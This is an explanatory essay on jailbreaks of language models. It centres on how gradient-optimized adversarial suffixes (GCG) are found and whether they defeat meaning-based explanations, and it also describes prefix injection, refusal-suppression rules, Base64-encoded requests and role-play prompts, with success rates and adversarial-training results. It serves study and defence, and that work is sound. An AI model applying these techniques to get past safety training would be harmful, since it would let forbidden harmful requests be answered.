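# Gradient-optimized adversarial suffixes and whether they undercut semantic explanations of jailbreaks

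## What is a jailbreak, and what makes an explanation of one semantic?

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks in public circulation are ordinary prose, such as a story in which a villain explains his plan. An optimized suffix is a short, mostly unreadable string that a computer search produces and an attacker appends to a request. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to choose the pieces of the string. These suffixes matter for theory as well as for security because the usual explanations of jailbreaks appeal to what the prompt means, and the suffixes seem to mean nothing.

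In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. In their mildest example, P is a question about what tools one needs to cut down a stop sign. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer, even one with poor advice, and fails if the model refuses.

Developers have not solved the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the success rate of such attacks as falling but still relatively high. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tried widely accessible jailbreaks on leading systems in weapons-related and hacking domains. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak tested, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

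### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and computes the probabilities again. The model's earlier output is therefore part of its input, and an answer that opens with "Sure, here is" will probably continue quite differently from one that opens with "I'm sorry".

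Developers first pretrain such a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, points out that good prediction takes more than grammar. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, for example, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. Post-training then adjusts the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful responses and discouraging harmful ones. Models learn to refuse during the safety part of post-training.

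A chat model receives the whole conversation as one continuous sequence of tokens. Software wraps the messages in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the Assistant's begins. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat-trained model still only continues this sequence. If the marker that opens the Assistant's turn is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The guide also describes prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words of the answer and the model writes the rest. An ordinary user cannot change the markers and controls only the text inside the user's turn. An optimized suffix sits at the end of that text, close to where the answer starts.

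The model processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers called an activation. An operation called attention updates the activation at each position with information from earlier positions, weighting some more heavily than others. The model therefore computes the first word of its answer from an activation that combines information from the request, the suffix and the template.

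Researchers can also split activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, which are active on text where people show those traits. When researchers inject one of these features into the activations, the Assistant shows that trait. Refusal has proved harder to analyse this way. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searched two small open models for sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance, but describes the internal causes of refusal as poorly understood.

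### Three jailbreaks side by side

One kind of jailbreak uses role-play. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) reproduces a prompt in which a villain, Dr. AI, has captured the hero and is explaining his plan in his underground headquarters. The attacker inserts the forbidden question into the villain's lines. In a second kind, the user asks about the stop sign directly and tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure" or, in an example from Wei and colleagues, "Absolutely! Here's". In a third kind, the user follows the question about the stop sign with a string of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. Zou and colleagues print only parts of their suffixes, including "restored into one sentence grammar using proper colon".

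In the role-play, a reader can point to the villain and say why he might help the attack, because villains in stories explain their plans. In the "Sure" prompt, the reader can point to the instruction. Explanations like these lead to predictions. If the words of the requested opening matter, replacing them with a neutral greeting should weaken the attack. When Wei and colleagues changed the requested opening to "Hello!" in a test on 32 harmful prompts, the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 22% to 6%.

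The unreadable string cannot be explained this way. Someone who notices "grammar" and "colon" in it may suspect an instruction about formatting, but cannot say why it would lead a model to explain how to cut down a stop sign, or which change of wording would stop it from working. Such strings can also work better than a readable instruction with a similar aim. Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that make an answer open with "Sure, here is", and compared them with simply asking for a similar opening. On 388 harmful requests to the early 2023 version of GPT-4, the plain instruction worked 13.1% of the time, and the better of two suffixes, both found on smaller open models, worked 34.5% of the time.

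### Explanations that appeal to meaning

A semantic explanation of a jailbreak attributes its success to what the prompt means to the model. Roughly, if the explanation is correct, another prompt with the same meaning should have a similar effect, and a prompt that only looks similar should not.

Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives account is semantic in its usual form. It holds that a jailbreak sets instruction following or text prediction against safety training, and an instruction can conflict with safety training only if the model recognizes it as an instruction. Character-based accounts are also semantic. The simulator account holds that a language model produces text by simulating characters or processes that the prompt makes likely, so a jailbreak succeeds by making a compliant character likely. In a recent version, the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training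 elicits and refines one such character, the Assistant.

In Wei and colleagues' other account, mismatched generalization, a jailbreak uses inputs that the model's abilities cover but its safety training does not. Such an explanation need not be semantic. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into an unbroken string of letters, digits and symbols. GPT-4 had evidently learned the encoding in pretraining and could follow encoded requests. The encoded question about the stop sign means the same as the plain one, which the model refuses, so meaning cannot explain why the model treats them differently. The likely explanation is that safety training contained nothing resembling Base64. The same kind of explanation could apply to a meaningless string, provided that the string was sufficiently unlike the safety data and the model could still follow the request beside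 it.

All of these accounts were developed around readable examples. In July 2023, the month GCG appeared, Wei and colleagues could still write that jailbreaks "tend to be human-interpretable". *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) continues to explain jailbreaks by the two failure modes from 2023, and the strategies it lists (personas, storytelling, fictional settings) are all human-readable.

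### Three senses in which a string can have meaning

People who call an optimized suffix meaningless may mean that a person cannot read it, that the model does not treat it like any ordinary phrase, or that it does not activate concepts the model learned from text. Experiments on harmless machine-made prompts show that one of these claims can be true when another is false.

Readability is a matter of degree. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a variant of GCG to find ten-token prompts that make a model produce a particular harmless sentence. They could delete at least one token from 73% of these prompts without changing the output. The last token was often intelligible and led naturally into the first word of the output. Of the other tokens, some were keywords loosely related to the output, and others were fillers that many unrelated tokens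 could replace. The four researchers also marked which tokens looked important. Their judgments were somewhat informative, since the median token they marked had only 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the tokens they judged replaceable. However, they could see the output, which made the task easier than interpreting the prompt alone. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) adds that the most influential token in an optimized prompt is most often a punctuation mark, which a human reader would be unlikely to consider first. Natural prompts show a similar dependence on punctuation.

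Whether a model treats a string as it treats an ordinary phrase is something researchers can measure without reading the string at all. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compare the answers that two prompts make likely. For an ordinary prompt p\* and a candidate p, they estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p\* ‖ p) = average of [log P(d | p\*) − log P(d | p)],

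where the average runs over answers d that the model gives to p\*. The divergence is zero when the two prompts make every answer equally probable, and it grows as they diverge. One of their ordinary prompts was "Describe the star formation process." Their search found the string "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4, working backwards from a hundred of the answers, proposed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. The comparison favours the string, because the search was minimising this very quantity. Even so, the garbled prompt stood in for the original better than a fluent English question did. (With the original beside it, one can just about make out "production of stars".)

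In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) partly tested whether models understand unreadable strings only by picking out the surviving English words. They used a search to rewrite short passages about invented entities as unreadable strings, then put plain questions about the passages to models that had played no part in the search. Accuracy averaged 98% with the original passages, 80% with the unreadable versions, and 54% when the words were merely shuffled and special characters added. On simple arithmetic stories, where the relations between quantities matter more, the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. Leftover words therefore explain much of the performance, but the search also preserved other information that the models could use.

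The last sense of meaning concerns processing inside the network, which can differ even when outputs are similar. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) gave two models human-written and machine-made prompts for the same factual tasks, such as naming the continent on which a place lies. The machine-made prompts worked better but activated largely different internal units. The overlap in active units, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. The researchers suggest that only natural prompts activate a "genuinely linguistic circuit". That is a strong reading of results from two models that were small even in 2023, and the overlap between kinds tended to be higher in the larger one. A concept may also spread over many units, so a different set of active units does not prove that familiar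 concepts are absent. Conversely, a suffix might activate a learned concept of agreement without resembling any English phrase in its overall effect.

### The puzzle as an argument

The case against semantic explanations can now take the form of premises and conclusions.

1. If a semantic explanation covers all jailbreaks, then every jailbreak works by conveying to the model a character who would comply or an instruction that competes with safety training.
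2. Some optimized suffixes are jailbreaks: they make safety-trained models comply with requests that the models otherwise refuse.
3. A person who reads these suffixes finds no such character or instruction in them.
4. If a person can find no such character or instruction in a string, the string conveys none to the model.
5. So some jailbreaks work without conveying a character or a competing instruction (from 2, 3 and 4).
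6. So no semantic explanation covers all jailbreaks (from 1 and 5).

Premise 2 is a matter of record. Premise 4 looks weakest, since it infers what a string does to a model from what a person can read in it, and the garbled prompt about stars is a counterexample. But the harmless experiments searched for strings that reproduce the effect or content of an ordinary text, whereas GCG optimizes only for a compliant opening, however the string produces it. Anyone who rejects premise 4 therefore still needs evidence that the suffixes themselves carry a character or an instruction in some form. Premise 3 is open to a simpler challenge, because Zou and colleagues noticed recognisable scraps of instruction in some, though not all, of their suffixes.

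A defender of semantic explanations can also accept the whole argument and lose rather little, by keeping those explanations for readable jailbreaks and assigning the suffixes some other cause. Marks and colleagues do roughly this when they attribute the suffixes' effect to "bugs" in the underlying model. The defender then needs a second kind of explanation and some way of telling which jailbreaks it covers.

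## How is an optimized suffix found?

In GCG, the attacker places an arbitrary string after the request, and a program changes the string one token at a time to improve a score. The score depends on probabilities that the model computes, so the attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Zou and colleagues therefore ran their searches on open models, which anyone can download.

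### The affirmative opening as a target

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that makes the model begin with an affirmative opening, the first words of a compliant answer. For the question about the stop sign, the target might be "Sure, here are the tools you need to cut down a stop sign". They give two reasons for not targeting one particular harmful answer. Most questions have many acceptable answers, some of them more probable than the one the attacker wrote down, and a suffix fitted to one answer is useful for only one question.

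They expect a model that begins this way to continue. A month earlier, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that starts its response with harmful words keeps producing harmful text without further interference. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) calls the target the "affirmation objective" and links it to prefilling.

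The score is called a loss, and lower is better. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the whole input, including the request, the suffix and the chat template, and let t₁, …, t_H be the tokens of the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target:

L = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x₁, …, xₙ) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the model initially gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0002 as the first word, and gives the rest of the opening a probability of 0.5 once "Sure" is in place. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.0001 and a loss of 9.2 (using natural logarithms), of which the first word accounts for 8.5. If a better suffix raises the probability of the opening to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. Every tenfold increase in probability lowers the loss by 2.3, so the search can measure progress long before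 the answers visibly change. At a probability of 0.001, the loss is already down to 6.9, although the model would still almost never produce the opening.

The target repeats the request because a bare "Sure" is too easy to obtain. Zou and colleagues point out that the suffix "Nevermind, tell me a joke" could make "Sure" more probable, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the forbidden question. A suffix that changes the subject scores badly with the longer target, because the model is unlikely to introduce a joke by announcing a list of tools.

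Even the longer target covers only the first few words of the answer. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 answers to GCG attacks and found that answers were often incomplete or off topic even when the loss was close to zero. In one of their examples, the model promises to explain how to plant a bomb and then gives gardening advice. A low loss therefore means the model will probably begin as intended, but someone still has to check whether it complied.

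### Why text is harder to search than images

Similar attacks on image recognition are much older and easier. A pixel's brightness is a number, so changing it very slightly changes the output slightly too. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises or falls with each input number, which shows the attacker which way to nudge every pixel. Tokens have no such intermediate values, since nothing lies halfway between "grammar" and "colon". The model does convert each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker with the weights could nudge those, but the result would normally match no real token, and a chatbot's users can enter only text. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens.

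In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues compared attacks that optimize images with attacks that optimize text. Their optimized images made chatbots that accept pictures produce a chosen toxic phrase in every test. Two existing text searches, each allowed to choose thirty tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak, the researchers built test problems on the older model GPT-2 that they had already solved by brute force. The better search solved only 11% of them. They conjectured that a stronger search would also succeed against text-only models. GCG, which two of them helped to develop, appeared the following month.

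### Shortlisting and testing swaps

GCG uses the gradient to make a rough forecast of what each swap would do. For this purpose, the program represents the token at a given position as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary: a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list has an entry g for each possible token. If token a is in place, the estimated effect of replacing it with token b is

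change in L ≈ g_b − g_a.

One backward pass through the model yields these estimates for every token at every position of the suffix, and takes little more computation than running the model. The estimates are unreliable because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly from one token to another, which is a good approximation for tiny steps but often a poor one for a complete swap. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, computes the actual loss for each, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. The next round starts from the new string and computes new gradients.

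The second step matters because the gradient's estimates can be wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, the current loss is 9.2 and the gradient is used to pick three swaps with estimated losses of 6.0, 6.5 and 7.0. When the program tries them, the actual losses are 9.9, 8.4 and 7.7. The first swap would have made the suffix worse, and GCG chooses the third because it has the lowest actual loss, even though its estimate was the worst of the three.

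Each token in a finished suffix was chosen because it lowered the loss given the tokens around it at the time. Later swaps may have changed those neighbours, so a token can remain when it no longer helps. This may explain the deletable tokens in Rakotonirina and colleagues' harmless prompts.

### Earlier searches

The gradient estimate comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), whose *HotFlip* changed single letters to mislead text classifiers. For example, replacing the "d" in "mood" with a capital "P" changed the label of a news story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech". When they swapped whole words, they required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one, because a classifier should change its output when "good" becomes "bad". Under that restriction, they could mislead a film review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Zou and colleagues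 suspect that this concern with preserving meaning is one reason nobody had built a reliable attack like theirs earlier. Jailbreaks do not need to preserve meaning, because the model is supposed to refuse a harmful request whatever string is added to it.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues then looked for a single string that would work on any input. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The string is obscure partly because the researchers had barred words that express sentiment, since allowing them would have made the task trivial. On another task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the search found the single word "nobody". When it was added to sentences that did follow, a model labeled 99.43% of them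 as contradictions. The researchers traced this to the training data, where "nobody" was strongly associated with contradictions. For GPT-2, the same method produced a string they describe as nonsensical, so it can find both strings with an obvious explanation and strings without one.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed GCG's direct ancestor, *AutoPrompt*, to find out what language models already knew. It writes prompts by using gradients to shortlist tokens and then testing those tokens exactly. The team gave RoBERTa a film review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and a blank, and used the word it predicted for the blank to classify the review as positive or negative. The classification was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for a prompt they had written themselves, "this movie was". The garbled prompt evidently drew on something the model had learned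 about praise and criticism.

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in that it compares swaps at every position in the string each round, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. *Claudini* (2026) counted more than 30 methods derived from GCG by March 2026 and used AI agents to develop better ones. Its objective is still the negative log-probability of a chosen target.

### One suffix for many requests

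A suffix found for one request might work only by altering the sense of that request. To obtain a universal suffix, one that works on many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses. Let s be the suffix, r_j the j-th training request, t_j its affirmative opening, and p_m the probabilities assigned by model m. The search then minimizes

L(s) = −Σₘ Σⱼ log p_m(t_j | r_j, s).

The opening changes with the request, while the suffix stays the same. A swap that lowers the loss by 3 on one request but raises it by 1 on each of four others raises the total by 1, so the search rejects it. Including several models in the sum favours strings that do not depend on the quirks of one network. If the models divide text into the same tokens, their gradients can be added directly. Zou and colleagues optimized the suffixes they tried on GPT-4 across several requests and models in this way.

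### Results on the attacked models

In the main 2023 test, Zou and colleagues attacked Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat with a separate suffix for each model. They fitted each suffix to 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. The attack success rate, the share of requests that the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out, was as follows.

| Model | 25 training requests | 100 held-out requests | Held-out requests, AutoPrompt |
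|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88% | 84% | 35% |

The suffixes worked almost as often on the new requests as on the 25 they were fitted to, so they cannot have depended on the wording of those 25. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the shared suffix did better than suffixes fitted to individual requests, which worked on 56 of 100. This suggests that the shared suffix acted on something common to many refusals, although the two tests used different requests.

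Other researchers have usually obtained lower figures. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B from 23.7% to 88%. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with its own requests and a trained classifier as judge, reports 31.8% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) reran the standard method with one suffix per request and GPT-4 as judge, and obtained 91% on Vicuna-7B, 40% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 45% on the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

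Some of the spread comes from chance in the search, and some from how researchers count successes. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same attacks on a very small Qwen model in two ways. The success rate was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful. They reached only 4.0% on OpenAI's larger open model GPT-OSS-20B, but they had kept their searches short to save computation. Carlini and colleagues showed with GPT-2 that a search can fail even when a working string exists. The exact rate matters little for the argument against semantic explanations, because its second premise requires only that some suffixes work.

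### What the objective leaves open

The search optimizes for an affirmative opening, such as "Sure, here is", and would have kept any string with the same effect on the probabilities. So when a model given a suffix answers this way, that is no evidence that the suffix means "agree" or describes someone agreeable.

The loss has no term for grammar, readability, or the presence of a character or an instruction. Carlini and colleagues say they made "no effort to ensure our attacks are semantically meaningful". Unreadable strings also vastly outnumber readable ones, and the search changes one token at a time without having to keep the string grammatical. It would therefore probably end on an unreadable string even if a plain sentence would have worked as well, so the suffixes' noisy appearance is weak evidence about how they work.

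In *Claudini*, AI agents developed search methods for forcing a model to output ten randomly drawn tokens, and the best methods brought the loss on these targets close to zero. Success with "Sure, here is" therefore need not depend on what "Sure" means. However, even random tokens can be produced by semantic means, through an instruction to repeat them, though only one of the agents, GPT-5.5, found that strategy. Minimizing the loss could therefore produce either a jailbreak suffix that contains a hidden instruction or one that makes "Sure" more likely by some route unrelated to meaning.

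## Can competing objectives or mismatched generalization explain a suffix that gives no instruction?

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The first requires something in the prompt that pulls the model towards answering, while the second requires only that safety training does not generalize to the prompt. Their evidence for both came from prompts that a person can read or decode.

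### How a readable instruction sets objectives against each other

Wei and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can force a model to choose between a forbidden answer and a response that training in text prediction and instruction following heavily penalizes. Their main example is prefix injection, which instructs the model to begin its answer with words such as "Absolutely! Here's". In their explanation, the model first follows this instruction because it looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Text prediction then favours compliance, because people who write such an opening rarely go on to decline.

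Refusal suppression relies more on instruction following. The user sets rules for the answer, such as not apologizing and never using the words "cannot" or "unfortunately". These rules make the usual first words of a refusal less likely, so the model starts differently. Text prediction then makes continuing more likely than an abrupt reversal.

For each attack, Wei and colleagues built a control that kept the prompt's form but changed what it asked for. The table gives the share of 32 harmful prompts that each model answered.

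| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden question alone | 3% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with a compliant opening | 22% | 0% |
| Instruction to begin with "Hello!" | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against refusing | 25% | 16% |
| Inverted rules ("Consider apologizing") | 0% | 0% |

The "Hello!" control tests the second step. GPT-4 can follow that instruction just as easily, but a refusal can naturally follow "Hello!". The inverted rules test whether the content of the instructions matters, and it does. Both results fit a semantic explanation, but the samples are small. With 32 prompts, 22% is seven answers and 6% is two. Claude v1.3 refused every time under prefix injection, so a harmless-looking instruction does not always start the process. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

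### What the training objective rewards

Wei and colleagues trace the competition to the training objective itself. GPT-4's predecessor InstructGPT learned from a reward for good answers, combined with a penalty for drifting away from the model that existed before this training. Let p₀(y | x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to answer y after prompt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward, which is high when the model refuses a harmful request. (In practice, p₀ is often a lightly fine-tuned version of the pretrained model.) For each prompt, training seeks the probabilities p that maximize

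J(x) = average of r(x, y) over answers y drawn from p − β · D(p ‖ p₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the price of moving away from p₀. The best possible p has a simple form:

p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. Substituting p\* into the objective gives J(x) = β log Z(x) − β · D(p ‖ p\*). The first term does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero when p equals p\* and positive otherwise.

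The reward therefore only reweights what the pretrained model would have written. Any answer that had some probability before training keeps some afterwards, as long as the rewards are finite. Zou and colleagues cite a related conjecture by Wolf and colleagues that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, prompts can still bring it back.

Suppose that every refusal of a harmful request earns the same reward, and that every compliant answer earns a reward lower by Δ. Then

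log odds of compliance after training = log odds of compliance before training − Δ/β.

Invented numbers can illustrate the second step of prefix injection. If the pretrained model's odds of complying with a request are 9 to 1 and Δ/β is 7, training divides those odds by e⁷, or about 1,100, and compliance falls to about 0.8%. Once the answer starts with "Sure, here is", the pretrained model's odds of continuing rather than backing out might be 10,000 to 1. Dividing by 1,100 still leaves odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of compliance. A reward gap large enough to make compliance rare at the first word is therefore too small to do so a few words later.

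The formula holds for each prompt separately, but training maximizes the average of J(x) over the prompts it samples. A prompt unlike any of these adds nothing to the average, so the objective doesn't determine the model's behaviour on it. That behaviour depends on how the network generalizes from what it learned elsewhere. Safety training samples practically none of the possible suffixes because there are so many.

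A suffix could thus raise the odds of compliance in two ways. It could make compliance more likely even for the pretrained model while leaving the effect of safety training intact, which would be competition between objectives. Or it could weaken the effect of safety training, so that the model behaves as if Δ/β were 2 instead of 7, which would be a failure to generalize. In the invented example, a suffix that worked only in the first way would have to raise the pretrained odds about 120-fold to make compliance as likely as refusal. Researchers could look for such a shift in open models whose pretrained versions are also public.

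Suffixes can work without competition in this exact sense. Vicuna, the open chatbot on which GCG succeeded most often, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, with no reward and no penalty for drifting. It still has tendencies from its earlier training to predict text, so a looser kind of competition remains possible.

### The two steps without an instruction

The second step of prefix injection applies to suffixes with little change, because text prediction favours continuing a compliant opening whether an instruction or a string of fragments produced it.

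Mismatched generalization also predicts this. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that prefill a compliant opening as mismatched generalization on the output side. The safety data may well contain the harmful request, but it did not prepare the model for an answer that has already begun to comply. The model continues either because text prediction overpowers a learned tendency to back out or because it never learned one.

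The first step is harder to apply to a suffix that gives no instruction, because it depends on the model following one. Zou and colleagues' comparison of suffixes with a plain request to start with "Sure, here's" is relevant to this step. They found a wider gap between the two on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Request to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% |
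| Best single suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% |

The suffix that worked best on GPT-3.5 was not the best on GPT-4, where its success rate was 29.1%, but both suffixes did far better than the instruction to say "Sure" on both models. The instruction never worked on the first Claude model tested, while one suffix succeeded 37.6% of the time. If the suffixes were merely garbled versions of that instruction, garbling would have to make it several times more effective.

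A defender of competing objectives can argue that garbling an instruction helps it get past safety training. Developers knew about "start with Sure" by 2023 and could train against it, and Zou and colleagues remark that slightly better alignment techniques often defeat it. A scrambled version might still work as an instruction without resembling those that models had been trained to resist. The comparison between the suffix and the plain instruction is also uneven, because the search tried a vast number of strings while the instruction had one fixed wording, so it does not rule out hidden instructions. But this defence needs both accounts, using competing objectives to explain why the model obeys and mismatched generalization to explain why safety training does not stop it.

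Another defence of competing objectives doesn't require the suffix to give an instruction. Perhaps the suffix makes "Sure" likely simply through text prediction, just as "Once upon" makes "a" likely, and this effect outweighs safety training. That may be true, but it is close to a restatement of what the gradient search found, and it explains nothing until someone finds out why the suffix has this effect.

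### What fails to generalize when the request stays in plain text

Mismatched generalization requires a prompt that falls outside the model's safety training but within its abilities. Results with Base64 show that both conditions matter. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful prompts and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6% of the time, and the remaining 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding, so its lower rate does not mean it was safer. The account correctly implies that an encoding can bypass a model's safety training only if the model can read it.

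In the same experiment, however, GPT-4 answered only 9% of the prompts and refused 88% when Wei and colleagues encoded the request in Base64 but did not ask for an encoded reply. Refusal had therefore carried over to Base64 requests fairly well, as long as the answer was in ordinary text. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the answer already written influences whether the model refuses, as it does in prefix injection. Much of the failure came from how the answer began, even in their clearest case of mismatched generalization.

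A suffix leaves the harmful request in plain English, in words that the model refuses when they stand alone. The model can still understand the request, so mismatched generalization explains the attack only if safety training fails to generalize, and it is unclear what exactly fails. The model might no longer recognize the request as harmful when noise follows it. It might recognize the harm but not refuse, because it learned to refuse from prompts that end normally. Or refusal might work until the suffix changes the first word of the answer, after which the model lacks practice in switching to a refusal. If recognition fails, the model should also misjudge the request when asked whether it is harmful with the suffix attached. If only the link to refusal fails, it could classify the request correctly and still comply.

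A suffix's strangeness alone does not explain why it works. Two older search methods, PEZ and GBDA, also produce odd strings of tokens that safety training is unlikely to have covered. *HarmBench* tested both methods and GCG on 200 self-contained harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the plain requests, none with PEZ or GBDA strings, and 34.5% with GCG strings. Vicuna-7B complied with 21.5% of the plain requests, 18.2% with PEZ, 16.3% with GBDA and 90.0% with GCG. PEZ and GBDA did no better than the plain requests on either model, though they should have done much better if any string outside the safety data could disable refusal.

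So mismatched generalization predicts that some strange strings will work, but not which ones. One could reply that distance from the safety data depends on how the network represents a prompt, not how the prompt looks, and that GCG's strings are farther away in this sense than PEZ's. The reply is reasonable, but it needs a measure of distance that does not depend on whether the attack succeeds, because otherwise calling a string "outside safety training" only restates that it works.

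Peláez-González and colleagues place GCG in a third category, adversarial robustness, rather than in either of Wei and colleagues' two, alongside the small pixel changes that mislead image classifiers. In their scheme, mismatched generalization concerns regions of text that safety training left out, while poor robustness concerns regions of harmful text that it covered with too few examples to make refusal reliable. Poor robustness better fits a plain harmful request with noise attached. But the boundary between no coverage and thin coverage is vague, and the robustness category also includes attacks that paraphrase a request in fluent English, so it does not separate meaningless strings from meaningful ones. It is also no better for predicting which strings will work.

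More recent tests of mismatched generalization have mostly used readable prompts. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one familiar jailbreak technique had a 14.3% success rate against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, while a combination of techniques had a 71.4% success rate. They conclude that the model learned particular patterns in safety training and that this learning did not extend to mixtures of them. Their evidence is thin, since the two rates represent success in one and five of seven categories of harm. They also suggest that the combinations overload the model's reasoning, which would be a different cause from a gap in the safety data.

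### Training models against suffixes

Adversarial training offers a more direct test. Developers generate attacks on a model, train it to refuse them, and repeat. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger dataset will not resolve competing objectives, because the problem is what training optimizes. If training on example suffixes removes the model's weakness to them, that favours mismatched generalization. If readable jailbreaks still work as well as before, the two kinds of attack probably have different causes.

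In 2024, the *HarmBench* team trained a model in this way with a method called R2D2. They kept a pool of harmful requests with suffixes and let GCG go on improving the suffixes against the model as it changed. For a request with suffix x, an affirmative opening t and a fixed refusal t_ref, training minimized

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(t_ref | x),

together with a loss on ordinary conversations that preserved the model's usefulness. The first term pushes the model away from the opening that GCG seeks, and the second pulls it towards refusing. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same pretrained model without this training. These are the success rates on the 200 self-contained requests.

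| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 83.0% | 1.0% |
| GCG suffix | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves human-written jailbreaks | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP, which searches over many such rewrites | 83.0% | 76.5% |

GCG searched for new suffixes against the finished model, but it could no longer reach a low loss, and the attack failed completely. PAIR and TAP still succeeded most of the time. Alone, these results would suggest that suffixes and readable jailbreaks exploit separate weaknesses.

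Results for the other readable attacks undermine that conclusion, because training on suffixes almost eliminated the human-written jailbreaks too. Zephyr is a weak baseline here because it complied with 83% of plain requests, so much of the improvement consists of learning to refuse those. Still, on R2D2, human-written jailbreaks succeeded only about 4 percentage points more often than plain requests, while TAP succeeded more than 75 points more often. The human-written prompts add a scenario around the request and GCG adds a suffix, but both leave the request itself unchanged, while PAIR and TAP reword it. R2D2 may therefore have learned to refuse familiar requests whatever surrounds them, without learning to recognize the same requests in other words. The pattern is only approximate, since prompts that a language model wrote from scratch, without feedback from the target, succeeded only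 1.6% of the time. Another possibility is that R2D2 learned to avoid one way of beginning its answers, and that reworded requests lead to answers that begin differently.

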